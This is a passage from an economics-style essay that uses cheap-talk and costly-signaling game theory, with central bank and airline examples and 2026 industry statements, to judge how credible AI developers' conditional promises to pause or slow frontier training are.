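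With the smaller shocks, the bank would accept the rule and make vague announcements. With the larger ones, the announcements would be more useful to the public, removing 63% of the variance in its estimate of the forecast instead of 42%, but the bank would prefer to keep its discretion. *When and how much to talk* (1990) also reports, as a surprising result, that the conditions that allow more precise announcements make the bank less likely to want this arrangement. It concludes that vague announcements mean something only if the bank can be constrained in some way. In the journal version, Garfinkel and Oh (1995) add that such talk "is not cheap".

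The restriction need not be a permanent rule. *The Credibility of Central Bank Announcements* (Hoeberichts, 2002) shows that a bank can also credibly say whether inflation will be high or low if it simultaneously announces the interest rate it is setting. The public can then compare the vague forecast with a definite action. When the bank faces two kinds of shock, some of its "high" and "low" statements are false, although they are right on average in the version with a fixed interest rate.

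Laboratory evidence also suggests that announcements do little to help a policymaker who isn't bound to a policy. Duffy and Heinemann (2018) had people play a monetary policy game with this kind of time inconsistency. Letting the central banker make announcements, or making policy more transparent, brought only small or temporary improvements, and reputation was a poor substitute for binding commitment.

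Stein's argument therefore supports a narrower claim, that a range can be credible when the speaker wants to mislead its listeners only a little and can't fine-tune their response. If the speaker will also be tempted to break its promise, something has to limit what it does later. A developer that promises to halt usually faces this temptation. Even if it is completely honest about how worried its leaders are, outsiders will still ask what it would gain by continuing once the trigger occurs.

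### What the Fed's drafts and the bond market show

Central banks may also be vague without wanting to mislead anybody. In *Reputation for Confidence* (Gáti and Handlan, 2025), a central bank receives an unreliable signal about the economy. Its confidence is how reliable it thinks the signal is, and its reputation for confidence is how reliable the public thinks the signal is. Suppose the signal indicates a shock of size 2, and the bank gives it a weight of 0.5, so the bank forecasts 1. If the public gives the signal a weight of 0.8, it would expect 1.6 after an exact announcement. The bank can prevent this overreaction by being vaguer. If the public underrated the bank's information, the bank would want to be more precise.

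In this model, the bank can reveal its exact signal of a shock only if its reputation matches its confidence and it doesn't want to create surprise inflation. In a summary for general readers, Gáti and Handlan (2026) compare a bank with a low reputation to a doctor who has a clear test result but mixed reviews from past patients, and so must choose words carefully. They call the model a cheap-talk game, but lying carries a risk because the public never again believes a bank it catches in a lie.

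Gáti and Handlan tested the model on 119 meetings of the Fed's policy committee between 2005 and 2019. Before each meeting, staff draft several versions of the statement the committee will release afterwards, usually three but sometimes as few as two or as many as nine. Gáti and Handlan used a language model to measure how far apart the most extreme drafts were. In December 2008, during the financial crisis, one draft kept the target interest rate at 1% while another treated naming a target as pointless. In April 2014 the drafts differed mainly in word order and a few adjectives. Gáti and Handlan measured confidence by counting words about uncertainty in the committee's transcripts, and reputation from newspaper articles that linked monetary policy with uncertainty.

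The drafts were 0.31 standard deviations closer together when confidence was one standard deviation higher, and 0.24 standard deviations further apart when reputation was one standard deviation higher. Gáti and Handlan describe these as changes of 31% and 24%, but they had standardized the data, so it is safer to read them as standard deviations. Both results fit the model. But the link with confidence also has a simpler explanation: a committee unsure about the economy will want drafts for more situations. The link with reputation is better evidence that the Fed chooses its vagueness strategically, but that link is weaker. In a second analysis, which followed the effects over time, a change in reputation had no significant effect on the precision of the drafts.

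Precise guidance can also cause problems even when people believe it. In *On the optimal precision of central bank communication*, Lakdawala, Seo and Shim (2026) studied how financial markets moved around the Fed's announcements. According to Wake Forest University, where two of them work, they used Treasury market data from 1994 to 2025 and found that markets reacted more strongly to news about the path of interest rates when the Fed's guidance was more precise. Lakdawala compares this with meeting a friend for lunch. A friend who turns up at 12:10 causes alarm after promising 12:02, but not after promising "around noon".

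Those reactions matter because large swings in bond prices change the wealth of households that own bonds, and so may change their spending. But precise guidance helps people tell whether a change in interest rates is temporary. The Fed has tried both precise and vague guidance. In 2011 it said that rates would stay low "at least through mid-2013", and at other times it has called its policy "data dependent".

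These reactions also suggest that traders don't dismiss precise guidance as empty. That doesn't refute Stein's model, because the Fed in it speaks only once and faces no penalty for misleading people, while the real Fed must deal with the same traders again at its next meeting. Even the Fed's 2011 promise was a range, since it gave only the earliest date for a rise in rates.

### A test for vague wording

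An institution may also choose to be vague because it benefits when the public knows less. In a model by Innocenti and Li (2025), a central bank with an inattentive public does best by staying vague when shocks are large, because vagueness lets it use surprise inflation to limit swings in unemployment. Cieslak, Malamud and Schrimpf (2019), in *Policy Announcement Design*, find that a policymaker's best announcements are vaguer when its beliefs differ from what the public expects.

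A vague statement is informative to outsiders when the organization would have chosen different words if its plans had been different. When Haubrich's regulator says "medium", the bank can infer that the regulator's preferred risk isn't 0.3, because at 0.3 the regulator would have been better off saying "low". If the regulator called its policy "prudent" whatever level of risk it preferred, the bank would learn nothing.

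A developer that simply wants as much trust as possible will say "a halt is likely" whatever the odds of a halt. Listeners therefore learn nothing from the statement, even though its literal meaning rules out low odds.

The Fed publishes the alternative drafts of its statements after about five years, so researchers can compare the statement it released with the ones it rejected. AI developers don't routinely publish their drafts, so outsiders have to compare a developer's wording with what it said in other circumstances, or with what other developers say.

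Anthropic's phrase "would strongly consider pausing" gives outsiders little information about how likely it is to pause. A developer could say it sincerely whether its chance of pausing was 5% or 95%. "More likely than not" also covers a wide range, but a developer with a 5% chance would have to lie to use it. "Strongly consider" is informative about the odds only if some developers with lower odds would have been unwilling to say even that.

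## When the speaker's own incentives make a stated plan credible

So far, halting has only hurt the developer, so outsiders have had to guess what kind of developer would follow through. But rivals also hear the announcement, and if one responds by halting too, halting may become the developer's own best choice. In that case, no one needs to enforce the plan.

Farrell and Rabin give two tests for a stated plan. A plan is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once others believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker would want others to believe it only when the speaker intends to carry it out. Baliga and Morris (2002) state these tests as exact conditions in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*. Let *u*(*a*, *r*) be the speaker's payoff when it takes action *a* and its rival takes action *r*, and let *b*(*a*) be the rival's best response to *a*.

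*Action a is self-committing if u(a, b(a)) > u(a′, b(a)) for every other action a′.*

*The game is self-signaling if u(a, b(a)) > u(a, r) for every action a and every response r other than b(a).*

The second condition means that the speaker wants its rival to make the best response to whatever the speaker actually does. A speaker with no reason to mislead its rival about its plans meets this condition.

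### Three games between two developers

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to halt training of their most capable models for six months or to race ahead. Neither sees the other's decision before making its own, but one of them can first announce "we will halt". The table lists the speaker's payoffs in three versions of the game. The rival's payoffs mirror them.

| Game | Both halt | Only the speaker halts | Only the speaker races | Both race |
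|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Aumann's game | 9 | 0 | 8 | 7 |

The first row might describe a world in which the government shuts down any developer that races alone. A speaker that expects its rival to believe the announcement and halt gets 3 by halting and 0 by racing, so the plan is self-committing. It is also self-signaling, because a speaker that meant to race would want its rival to race too (1 against 0) and would announce that it planned to race. The announcement to halt is therefore believable, and it is enough to move both developers to the better outcome even if they have been racing out of habit.

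In the prisoner's dilemma, announcing a halt has no effect. A developer does better by racing if its rival halts (a payoff of 8 rather than 7), and also if its rival races (6 rather than 5). The speaker therefore has no reason to keep its word, and a rival that believed it would still race. Both would prefer a joint halt to a joint race, but talking doesn't produce one. Farrell and Rabin add that people playing for moderate stakes often behave as if they wanted to cooperate whenever the other side did, which makes their game closer to a coordination game.

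The game theorist Robert Aumann published the third game in 1990. Farrell and Rabin describe it as two hunters who can catch a stag together or rabbits separately. In the halting version, a developer that expects its rival to halt gets 9 by halting too and 8 by racing, so "we will halt" is self-committing. But the announcement fails the second test, because a developer that plans to race also wants its rival to halt, which gives it 8 instead of 7.

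### Why a developer that plans to race would also promise to halt

Halting is very risky for a developer in Aumann's game. If *p* is the chance that the rival halts, the expected payoff is 9*p* from halting and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from racing, so halting is better only if *p* is above 87.5%. For an announcement to move a listener from 50% to above that threshold, a developer that will halt must be more than seven times as likely to make it as one that will race. Aumann objects that both would make it, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

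Suppose the speaker announces a halt and thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will believe the announcement and halt, and that otherwise the rival will race. The speaker would then get 4.5 on average by halting and 7.5 by racing. If it stayed quiet and the rival were certain to race, it would get 7. The speaker therefore does best by promising to halt and then racing.

Now suppose the speaker thinks there is a 95% chance that the rival will believe its promise to halt. Halting then has an expected payoff of 8.55, compared with 7.95 for racing, so the speaker makes the same promise and keeps it. Whether the promise is sincere therefore depends on whether the speaker expects the rival to believe it. The rival can reason the same way, so both trust and distrust can be self-sustaining.

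Joseph Farrell holds that in such a game the first test is enough. A speaker that expects to be believed has an incentive to follow through, and it will announce a joint halt because that is also the outcome it prefers. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate. *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection* (Jamison 2012) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which players can talk for as long as they like before acting. They take an announcement seriously only if it is close to a best response to what the others seem likely to do. If the conversation settles, it does so on an equilibrium, and players who talk sensibly reach an efficient one. But Jamison requires announcements to be self-committing and not self-signaling, and assumes that everyone knows everyone's payoffs.

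Much of the disagreement is about when the speaker decides what to do. If it decides after speaking, its announcement can change the decision by changing what it expects the rival to do. If it has already decided to race, the announcement is a claim about a decision the rival can't see, and the speaker has a reason to lie.

### When only the speaker knows what a halt would cost

Outsiders rarely know which game a developer is playing. Baliga and Morris study this problem using an example of two firms deciding whether to invest in new software. The example works equally well, with the same numbers, for firms deciding whether to halt.

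Halting reduces a developer's payoff by 90 if it is earnest and by 110 if it is an opportunist. If both developers halt, each gains 100, perhaps because the pause gives them time to solve a shared safety problem. A developer that halts alone gains nothing from its halt. Each developer also gets a further amount *x* whenever its rival halts, whether or not it halts too. An opportunist never halts, because it would lose 10 from its own halt even if its rival also halted.

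The rival is known to lose 90 if it halts alone, and it thinks there is an 80% chance that the speaker is earnest. If nobody says anything, the rival can expect to gain at most 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 from halting, so it races. An earnest speaker then races too, although both would have gained from halting together.

Whether talk can solve this depends on *x*. Suppose *x* is −1, because a halt by one developer draws unwelcome attention to any that carry on. An opportunist then prefers its rival to race, so it admits that it won't halt. An earnest speaker says that it will, the rival believes it, and both halt. Now suppose *x* is +1, because a rival's halt sends the opportunist a few customers. The opportunist now claims to be earnest, so the rival's estimate stays at 80% and nobody halts. The change in *x* makes a joint halt impossible, even though it raises the value of one from 9 to 11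 for each side.

According to a footnote in the paper, only the opportunist's *x* matters, so an earnest developer can benefit from its rival's halt and still be believed, as long as the halt would hurt a developer determined to race. This condition is awkward for AI developers because the developer most determined to race probably has the most to gain from a rival's absence.

Baliga and Morris prove that, when the speaker has private information, an equilibrium with complete honesty exists if the game is self-signaling for every type and each type's plan is both self-committing and the one it would choose if it could bind itself in advance. The last condition rules out a different kind of lie, in which an earnest speaker pretends to be an opportunist so that its rival will race. An earnest speaker would do this if its *x* were −11, because it would get −1 from a joint halt and 0 from a joint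 race.

The other result is that talk has no effect if the listener has only two possible responses and every type of speaker prefers the same one, whatever the speaker plans to do. The first halting game with the regulator is an example.

However, this result can fail when both sides speak. Suppose *x* is +1 for everyone, and each developer's cost is 10 with probability 1/2, 90 with probability 1/3 and 110 with probability 1/6. Both developers speak at the same time, each saying either "probably" or "only if I'm certain". In one equilibrium, developers with a cost of 90 say "only if I'm certain" and the others say "probably".

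- If both say "only if I'm certain", both halt.
- If both say "probably", those with a cost of 10 halt and those with a cost of 110 race. Each side faces a 75% chance that the other will halt, and a developer with a cost of 10 needs only 10%.
- If they say different things, both race.

A developer with a cost of 110 wants its rival to halt as often as possible, so it says "probably", which gets the rival to halt 50% of the time, compared with 33% for the other phrase. A developer with a cost of 90 won't halt unless it is at least 90% sure of its rival, so it prefers the other phrase, which works less often but makes the rival's halt certain when it does. The chance that both halt is 36%, compared with at most 25% if they couldn't talk. So an exchange of conditional statements can be informative even though every developer gains from its rival's halt, because developers differ in how much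 certainty they need.

### What people do when they can announce plans

Baliga and Morris say that experiments seem to favour Farrell, citing *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000). In that paper, Gary Charness tested Aumann's argument by having one player in each pair send a message about its move in a game of this kind. The messages were very effective in bringing pairs to the better outcome when senders spoke before choosing, but much less effective when senders chose first. This fits the idea that an announcement works partly by changing the speaker's own decision. It also suggests that outsiders should give less weight to a developer's stated plan if they think its board has already made up its mind.

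Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton found more support for Aumann in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001). Communication also moved players towards the better outcome in their games, but it was less effective when a player wanted the other to cooperate regardless of what the player itself chose. Aumann therefore seems to have been right that this incentive weakens talk, but to have overstated the effect in claiming that it makes talk useless.

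Who talks also matters. According to Jamison's summary of earlier coordination experiments, two-way communication greatly raises the chance of an efficient outcome. But Farrell and Rabin describe an experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which the players disagreed about which outcome was best, and two-way talk was much less effective than one-way talk. Farrell and Rabin compare the problem to two people on a sidewalk who keep stepping into each other's way. Developers that all want a joint halt could still get stuck like this if each wants different terms.

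With more than two players, players can use announcements to deter others. Sundali and Seale, in *The Value of Cheap-Talk and Costly Signals in Coordinating Market Entry Decisions*, had 80 people play in groups of 20 for 50 rounds. Each round, they learned a market's capacity and could signal that they would enter, signal that they would stay out, or give no indication. They then saw how many people had sent each signal and chose whether to enter. Staying out always paid 1. Entering paid 1, plus 2 for each unit of unused capacity or minus 2 for each entrant above capacity. Signals were free in half of the groups, and in the other half players who acted against their own signal paid a fine of about 12 cents.

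| Signal | Share of signals, free | Kept, free | Share of signals, with fine | Kept, with fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Enter" | 69% | 60% | 36% | 98% |
| "Stay out" | 19% | 78% | 19% | 95% |
| No indication | 12% | n/a | 45% | n/a |

When signals were free, players who went on to enter had signaled "enter" 82% of the time, and those who stayed out had done so 55% of the time. An "enter" signal therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, enough to raise the estimated chance of entry from 50% to 60%. "Stay out" was more informative, with a ratio of about 3.5 in favor of staying out. The theory would suggest this, since a player who wants the market to themselves has a reason to claim they will enter and no reason to claim the opposite. Some of the broken signals were probably not lies, though. Players saw the totals before they chose, and someone who sincerely planned to enter might have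 reconsidered after seeing that 15 others had also signaled "enter".

Neither kind of signal made the groups better off. In earlier experiments without signals, the number of entrants already followed the market's capacity closely, so signals could do little to improve the match. The groups could have earned more if fewer players had entered. With a capacity of 8, a group earns 34 in total at the equilibrium with seven entrants and 20 at the one with eight, but it would earn 52 with four entrants. However, each player outside the market would then gain by entering, and the groups showed no movement towards holding back. A joint slowdown by many developers would require this kind of restraint.

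### Companies that announce their capacity

Real competitors meet repeatedly, which changes what a promise of restraint can achieve. Farrell and Rabin consider two firms that have been competing normally until one says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." They interpret this as a proposal that both restrict output until one cheats, and then both return to competing. If the firms care enough about future profits, neither would want to cheat, so the proposal is self-committing. But it isn't self-signaling, because a firm that plans to cheat would also like its rival to cut output for one period.

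In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that proposes cutting output and then cheats gets 8 in the first round and 6 in every later round. Without the proposal it would have gotten 6 in every round, so it gains 2 from the lie and loses nothing. But Farrell and Rabin note in a footnote that the proposal becomes self-signaling if cheating leads to something sufficiently worse than ordinary competition. If the betrayed rival retaliated so that the cheat got 5 instead of 6 for the next three rounds, the cheat would gain 2 and then lose 3 (ignoring any discount for delay), so only a firm that meant to cut output would make the offer.

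Antitrust law treats such talk as dangerous even though it is cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin think the experimental evidence generally supports the law, and field evidence on airlines does too. In *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry* (2022), Gaurab Aryal, Federico Ciliberto and Benjamin Leyden searched transcripts of the older US airlines' earnings calls with investors for talk of "capacity discipline", meaning restraint in adding seats. When all the older airlines serving a market had been talking about it, they offered about 2% fewer seats there. The reduction appeared only when all of them talked about it, which counts against the simpler explanation that each airline was telling investors about cuts it would have made anyway.

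The effect is small, and it comes from companies that watch each other's schedules and meet again every quarter. Still, by Aumann's argument there should have been no effect, because "capacity discipline" is a vague phrase that binds nobody, and each airline wanted its rivals to practise it regardless of its own plans.

Announcing an expansion may have the opposite effect on rivals, persuading them to stay away. In *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (1997), Laurits Christensen and Richard Caves studied new capacity that North American paper companies announced and later built or abandoned. Whether a company went ahead depended partly on what its rivals announced in the meantime. The company could therefore still revise its announced plan, much like the signals of entry in the laboratory.

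### The 2026 calls for a joint slowdown

AI developers and their staff called for a joint slowdown several times in 2026. Each call implies something about the payoffs, but the calls don't always imply the same game.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, contains a conditional promise. The company expected that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and systems existed to verify it. A developer that would keep this promise is in Aumann's game, since it would rather halt than race once its rivals have halted. But the document also warns that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since a developer that secretly carried on might end up in front. A developer that gives in to that incentive is in a prisoner's dilemma.

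The two passages are consistent if a halt can be verified. A developer that can't race in secret can't get the outcome in which only its rival halts, so it has to choose between a joint halt and a joint race. In all three games it prefers the joint halt. Anthropic also wrote that a pause by one lab alone would accomplish much less, changing who was in front without creating a wider deliberative process. It added that a credible pause needs a specified trigger, conditions for lifting it and an adjudicator. Anthropic left the last two open in its own promise.

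In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A developer that halts alone does badly in both Aumann's game and the prisoner's dilemma, so this description fits either one. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would help establish common knowledge of the possible need for coordination, meaning that everyone would know about it and know that the others knew. That would help in Aumann's game, where each developer needs to be 87.5% sure that the other will halt. It wouldn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides already know that a joint halt is better and race anyway. Most of the signatories also don't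 decide what their companies do.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published the essay calling for a slower pace on the morning of September 12. Within nine hours, Elon Musk had written that "Dario is right", Altman had agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct. None of the endorsements Berkowitz quotes specified how much the speaker's own company would slow down or when.

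In Amodei's plan, Anthropic committed unilaterally to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, but limits on the pace of progress required coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. The unilateral step was not itself a slowdown, although it would make one easier to verify. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and that it didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

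Agreement among four companies is harder to rely on than agreement between two. Suppose each has Aumann's payoffs, and a single company that keeps racing spoils the halt for everyone else. If a developer thinks each of its three rivals is 95% likely to halt, and that their decisions are independent, the chance that all three will halt is about 86%, just short of the 87.5% it needs to justify halting. Chinese developers make the problem worse. Amodei wrote that pacing within democracies could go no further than US companies' lead allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead.

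A company's promise to slow down a little is more believable than a promise to stop, because it loses less if its rival doesn't do the same. Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. If a developer that slowed down alone got 5 in Aumann's game instead of 0, it would need to be only 67% sure that its rival would slow down too.

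According to Berkowitz, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Slowing down alone would be strong evidence that a developer was earnest, but refusing would be little evidence that it wasn't, because in Aumann's game even an earnest developer races if it expects its rivals to.

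Skeptics also pointed to the speaker's position in the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may favor a joint slowdown because it preserves that lead, whether or not the company worries about safety. Its call for one is therefore weaker evidence of concern for safety than the same call from a company that expected to lose ground.

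### What "we will if others do" reveals

A developer with Aumann's payoffs would say "we will halt if others do" because it is true. One with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would say it because it might persuade a rival to halt. If the rival doesn't halt, neither kind of developer has to do anything. Suppose that 95% of the first kind and 90% of the second would make the statement, and that an outsider initially thinks the two kinds are equally likely. Hearing the statement should raise the outsider's estimate that the developer would keep its word only from 50% to 51%.

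Adding "if we can verify it" helps less than one might expect. A developer that would cheat in secret still prefers a verified joint halt to a joint race (7 against 6), so it can sincerely support verification. A developer has reason to oppose it only if it would rather race than have everybody halt, perhaps because it expects to win. Support for a verified halt is thus some evidence that a developer doesn't prefer racing, but not that it would halt if nobody were checking. Even a developer that hopes to win can safely offer support if it thinks verification will never be ready.

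The condition also affects the odds of a halt more than the developer's sincerity does. Suppose there is a 5% chance that rivals will verifiably halt, and a 90% chance that an earnest developer would then join them. Even an outsider who was certain that the developer was earnest would put its overall chance of halting this way at only 4.5%, and that estimate could not rise unless the 5% changed.

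Events after the company heads spoke on September 12 gave outsiders little reason to think a joint pause had become more likely. On September 29, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei, while still arguing for a slower pace, wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". A company that holds this view can promise to pause if everyone else does while doubting that it will ever have to.

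## What makes an announcement costly, and what the cost shows

A developer can say "We will halt if others do" just as easily whether or not it means it. Outsiders could learn more from an announcement that is harder on a developer that doesn't mean it than on one that does. Economists call such an act or statement a costly signal. Michael Spence explained the idea in 1973 with job applicants who get an education to show employers that they are able. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in Spence's model, but it still works as a signal because able people find it easier.

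### Why the price has to differ

Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a developer of either type. The signal is to let outside inspectors watch every training run. It costs an earnest developer 4, and it costs an opportunist 14 because the opportunist has more to hide. The earnest developer gains 6 by inviting the inspectors, while the opportunist would lose 4. Only the earnest developer sends the signal, so the signal reveals its type. Spence's condition for this is:

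*cost to the earnest developer < value of being believed < cost to the opportunist.*

Now suppose the inspectors cost both types 4. If the regulator relied on any developer that invited them, both types would gain 6 by inviting them. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so the regulator would learn nothing from the invitation, even though it was expensive.

Both types can even get stuck bearing the cost of such a signal. Suppose the regulator starts out 75% sure that the developer is earnest. With the halting odds used earlier (70% for an earnest developer and 10% for an opportunist), it puts the chance of a halt at 55%, which is enough for it to rely on the developer without any signal. But if it treats a refusal to invite inspectors as proof of opportunism, both types invite them, at a cost of 4, to avoid suspicion. Each ends up with 6 instead of 10, and the regulator is still 75% sure that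 the developer is earnest.

An outsider therefore has to ask how much the same act would have cost a developer with no intention of halting, and how much that developer stood to gain from being believed. A cost of 14 would deter such a developer if being believed were worth 10, but not if a coming share sale raised that value to 20.

Partial separation can still be useful. Suppose 30% of opportunists would find the inspectors worth the cost. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A regulator that began at even odds would become 77% sure the developer was earnest and would put the chance of a halt at 56%, which is high enough to rely on the announcement.

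### Paying now or paying later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a threat or commitment credible. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops, or they can tie their hands by creating a cost they will suffer only if they don't follow through. Fearon's example of tying hands is a public threat, because voters may punish a leader who backs down.

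A developer would sink costs by cancelling a profitable product to show that it takes safety seriously. It would tie its hands by depositing money that it forfeits if the trigger occurs and it carries on. Suppose the deposit is 40 and the trigger has a 50% chance of occurring. If it occurs, an earnest developer has a 30% chance of carrying on, so it expects to lose 0.5 × 0.3 × 40 = 6. An opportunist has a 90% chance of carrying on, so it expects to lose three times as much, 18. If being believed is worth 10, only the earnest developer makes the deposit.

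The deposit no longer separates the two types when the trigger is unlikely. If the trigger has a 10% chance of occurring, the expected losses fall to 1.2 and 3.6, and both types make the deposit. The deposit would have to exceed 111 to deter the opportunist.

These calculations hold the odds of a halt fixed, but a penalty gives the developer another reason to halt. Sunk costs don't have this effect, since the money is gone either way. Suppose the deposit raised the earnest developer's chance of halting from 70% to 90% and the opportunist's from 10% to 50%. Even if both types made the deposit and the regulator learned nothing about which it faced, the chance of a halt would rise from 40% to 70%.

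In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this increases the risk of war. The equivalent risk for a developer is a halt that later evidence shows to be pointless. An earnest developer might refuse a large penalty because of this risk, so a refusal isn't proof of bad faith.

Fearon acknowledges that real leaders sometimes bluff, which the model doesn't explain. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilizing troops both costs money whatever happens and improves the chance of winning a war. In a model that includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible. The historical evidence for tied hands is also weak. Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that leaders' fear of punishment at home played a crucial part in any of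 them. One reason may be that governments like being able to back out of their commitments. Anthropic also kept that option, since its board can amend the company's safety policy.

### Installments and prepayments

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, notes that Fearon's two types differ in when the speaker bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does later. Combining these differences gives four types, Fearon's two and two others. The speaker bears installment costs in the future whether or not it keeps its word. It bears reducible costs now but recovers some of them by keeping its word.

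*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this list to AI. The last column of the table adds an example for a promised halt.

| Type of cost | When the speaker pays | CSET's AI example | Example for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities | Cancelling a profitable product |
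| Tied hands | Later, if it backs out | Public commitments to test models | A deposit it forfeits by carrying on |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems | Years of fees for outside inspectors |
| Reducible | Now, with some recovered later | Investment in more interpretable models | Buying the right to suspend computing contracts |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands but not sunk costs, which are the same whether or not the sender backs down. It also leaves out Spence's condition, which several of CSET's examples may not meet. A licensing requirement, which CSET lists under sunk costs, applies to every developer that wants to operate. Interpretable models may be worth building for commercial reasons alone.

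One of CSET's three case studies covers companies that release language models. It treats Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released something similar as an installment cost. Anthropic probably lost customers by waiting. How much the delay revealed depends on whether a less cautious company in the same position would also have waited, for instance because its product wasn't ready. The same question applies to OpenAI's pause in August 2026. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET report and used to sit on OpenAI's board, called that pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

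Costs spread over time have a further weakness as signals, because the speaker can stop incurring them. Anthropic released its Mythos and Fable models with safeguards that made them refuse some requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company was trying to scale back some of these safeguards after customers complained about the number of refusals. Outsiders who took the lost business as a sign of commitment should have expected the signal to last only as long as Anthropic was willing to keep losing business.

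Reducible costs may be the best kind for signaling a promised halt. Quek compares them to packing your bags after a quarrel. Packing makes a threat to move out more believable because part of the work is already done. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of US personnel at Guantanamo, which would have lowered the cost of a war without making the United States more likely to win it.

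Suppose a developer pays 12 now for the right to suspend its computing contracts, which would save it 12 if it halted. If the trigger has a 50% chance of occurring, an earnest developer has a 35% chance of halting and expects to get back 4.2, so its net cost is 7.8. An opportunist has a 5% chance of halting and expects to get back 0.6, so its net cost is 11.4. If being believed is worth 10, only the earnest developer buys the right. The purchase also makes halting cheaper if the trigger occurs. An outsider who wants to know whether a developer would halt can therefore ask what it has done to prepare.

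Quek tested how credible people find threats that carry each type of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory and that the threat had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
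|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost raised credibility only when X could recover it by keeping its word. For the other three types of cost, the average rating fell slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Participants may have reasoned that a country willing to pay only 2 when it could have paid 10 wasn't very determined. The rows are hard to compare because ratings of the free threats varied with how the question described the cost. The ratings also measure what bystanders believe, not whether senders who pay more are more likely to follow through. In an earlier experiment by Quek, senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but receivers gave way just as often without the signal.

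*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) gives two reasons to doubt that outsiders should focus on stated commitments: AI work is complex enough that they may struggle to judge whether a commitment is credible, and they may not be in a position to demand one. It suggests also looking at what organizations reveal in ordinary business, and at practices such as allowing audits.

### When the listener imposes the cost

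A free message can also deter bluffing if the listener might respond in a way that hurts the sender. In 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it couldn't guarantee its neutrality. No voters heard the reply, and Germany spent nothing on it, yet Russia afterwards expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, explains that both governments knew even a veiled threat might push Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's main enemy. Germany would hardly have run that risk over something it didn't care about.

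Suppose a threat raises a country's chance of getting its way by 50 percentage points but also creates a 25% chance of a hostile alliance, which would mean a loss of 20. The threat's expected cost is 5. A country that values the issue at 20 gains an expected 10 from the threat, for a net gain of 5. A country that values the issue at 6 gains only 3, so it is better off keeping quiet. The expected cost is the same for both, but the more resolved country has more to gain.

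Trager still counts such a message as cheap talk, because the cost comes from the listener's response and not from sending it. A developer's statement that it would probably halt can work the same way. The statement is free to make, but a customer who hears it may sign a long contract with a rival.

In the model, a resolved state sometimes hides its resolve because a warning would give its opponent time to prepare. A developer that intended to halt might likewise say nothing if it expected a warning to drive away customers it would need to survive the halt. Silence would then be weaker evidence of opportunism than in the first halting example.

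### When exaggeration has a price

Most announcements fall between free talk and a deposit of money, because lying usually has some cost. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists several sources: audits that lead to penalties, the work of fabricating evidence, and people's dislike of lying. Kartik adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model. With *t*, *a* and *b* as before (true odds, trust and bias) and *r* for the probability the developer states, its payoff becomes:

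*−(a − t − b)² − k(r − t)².*

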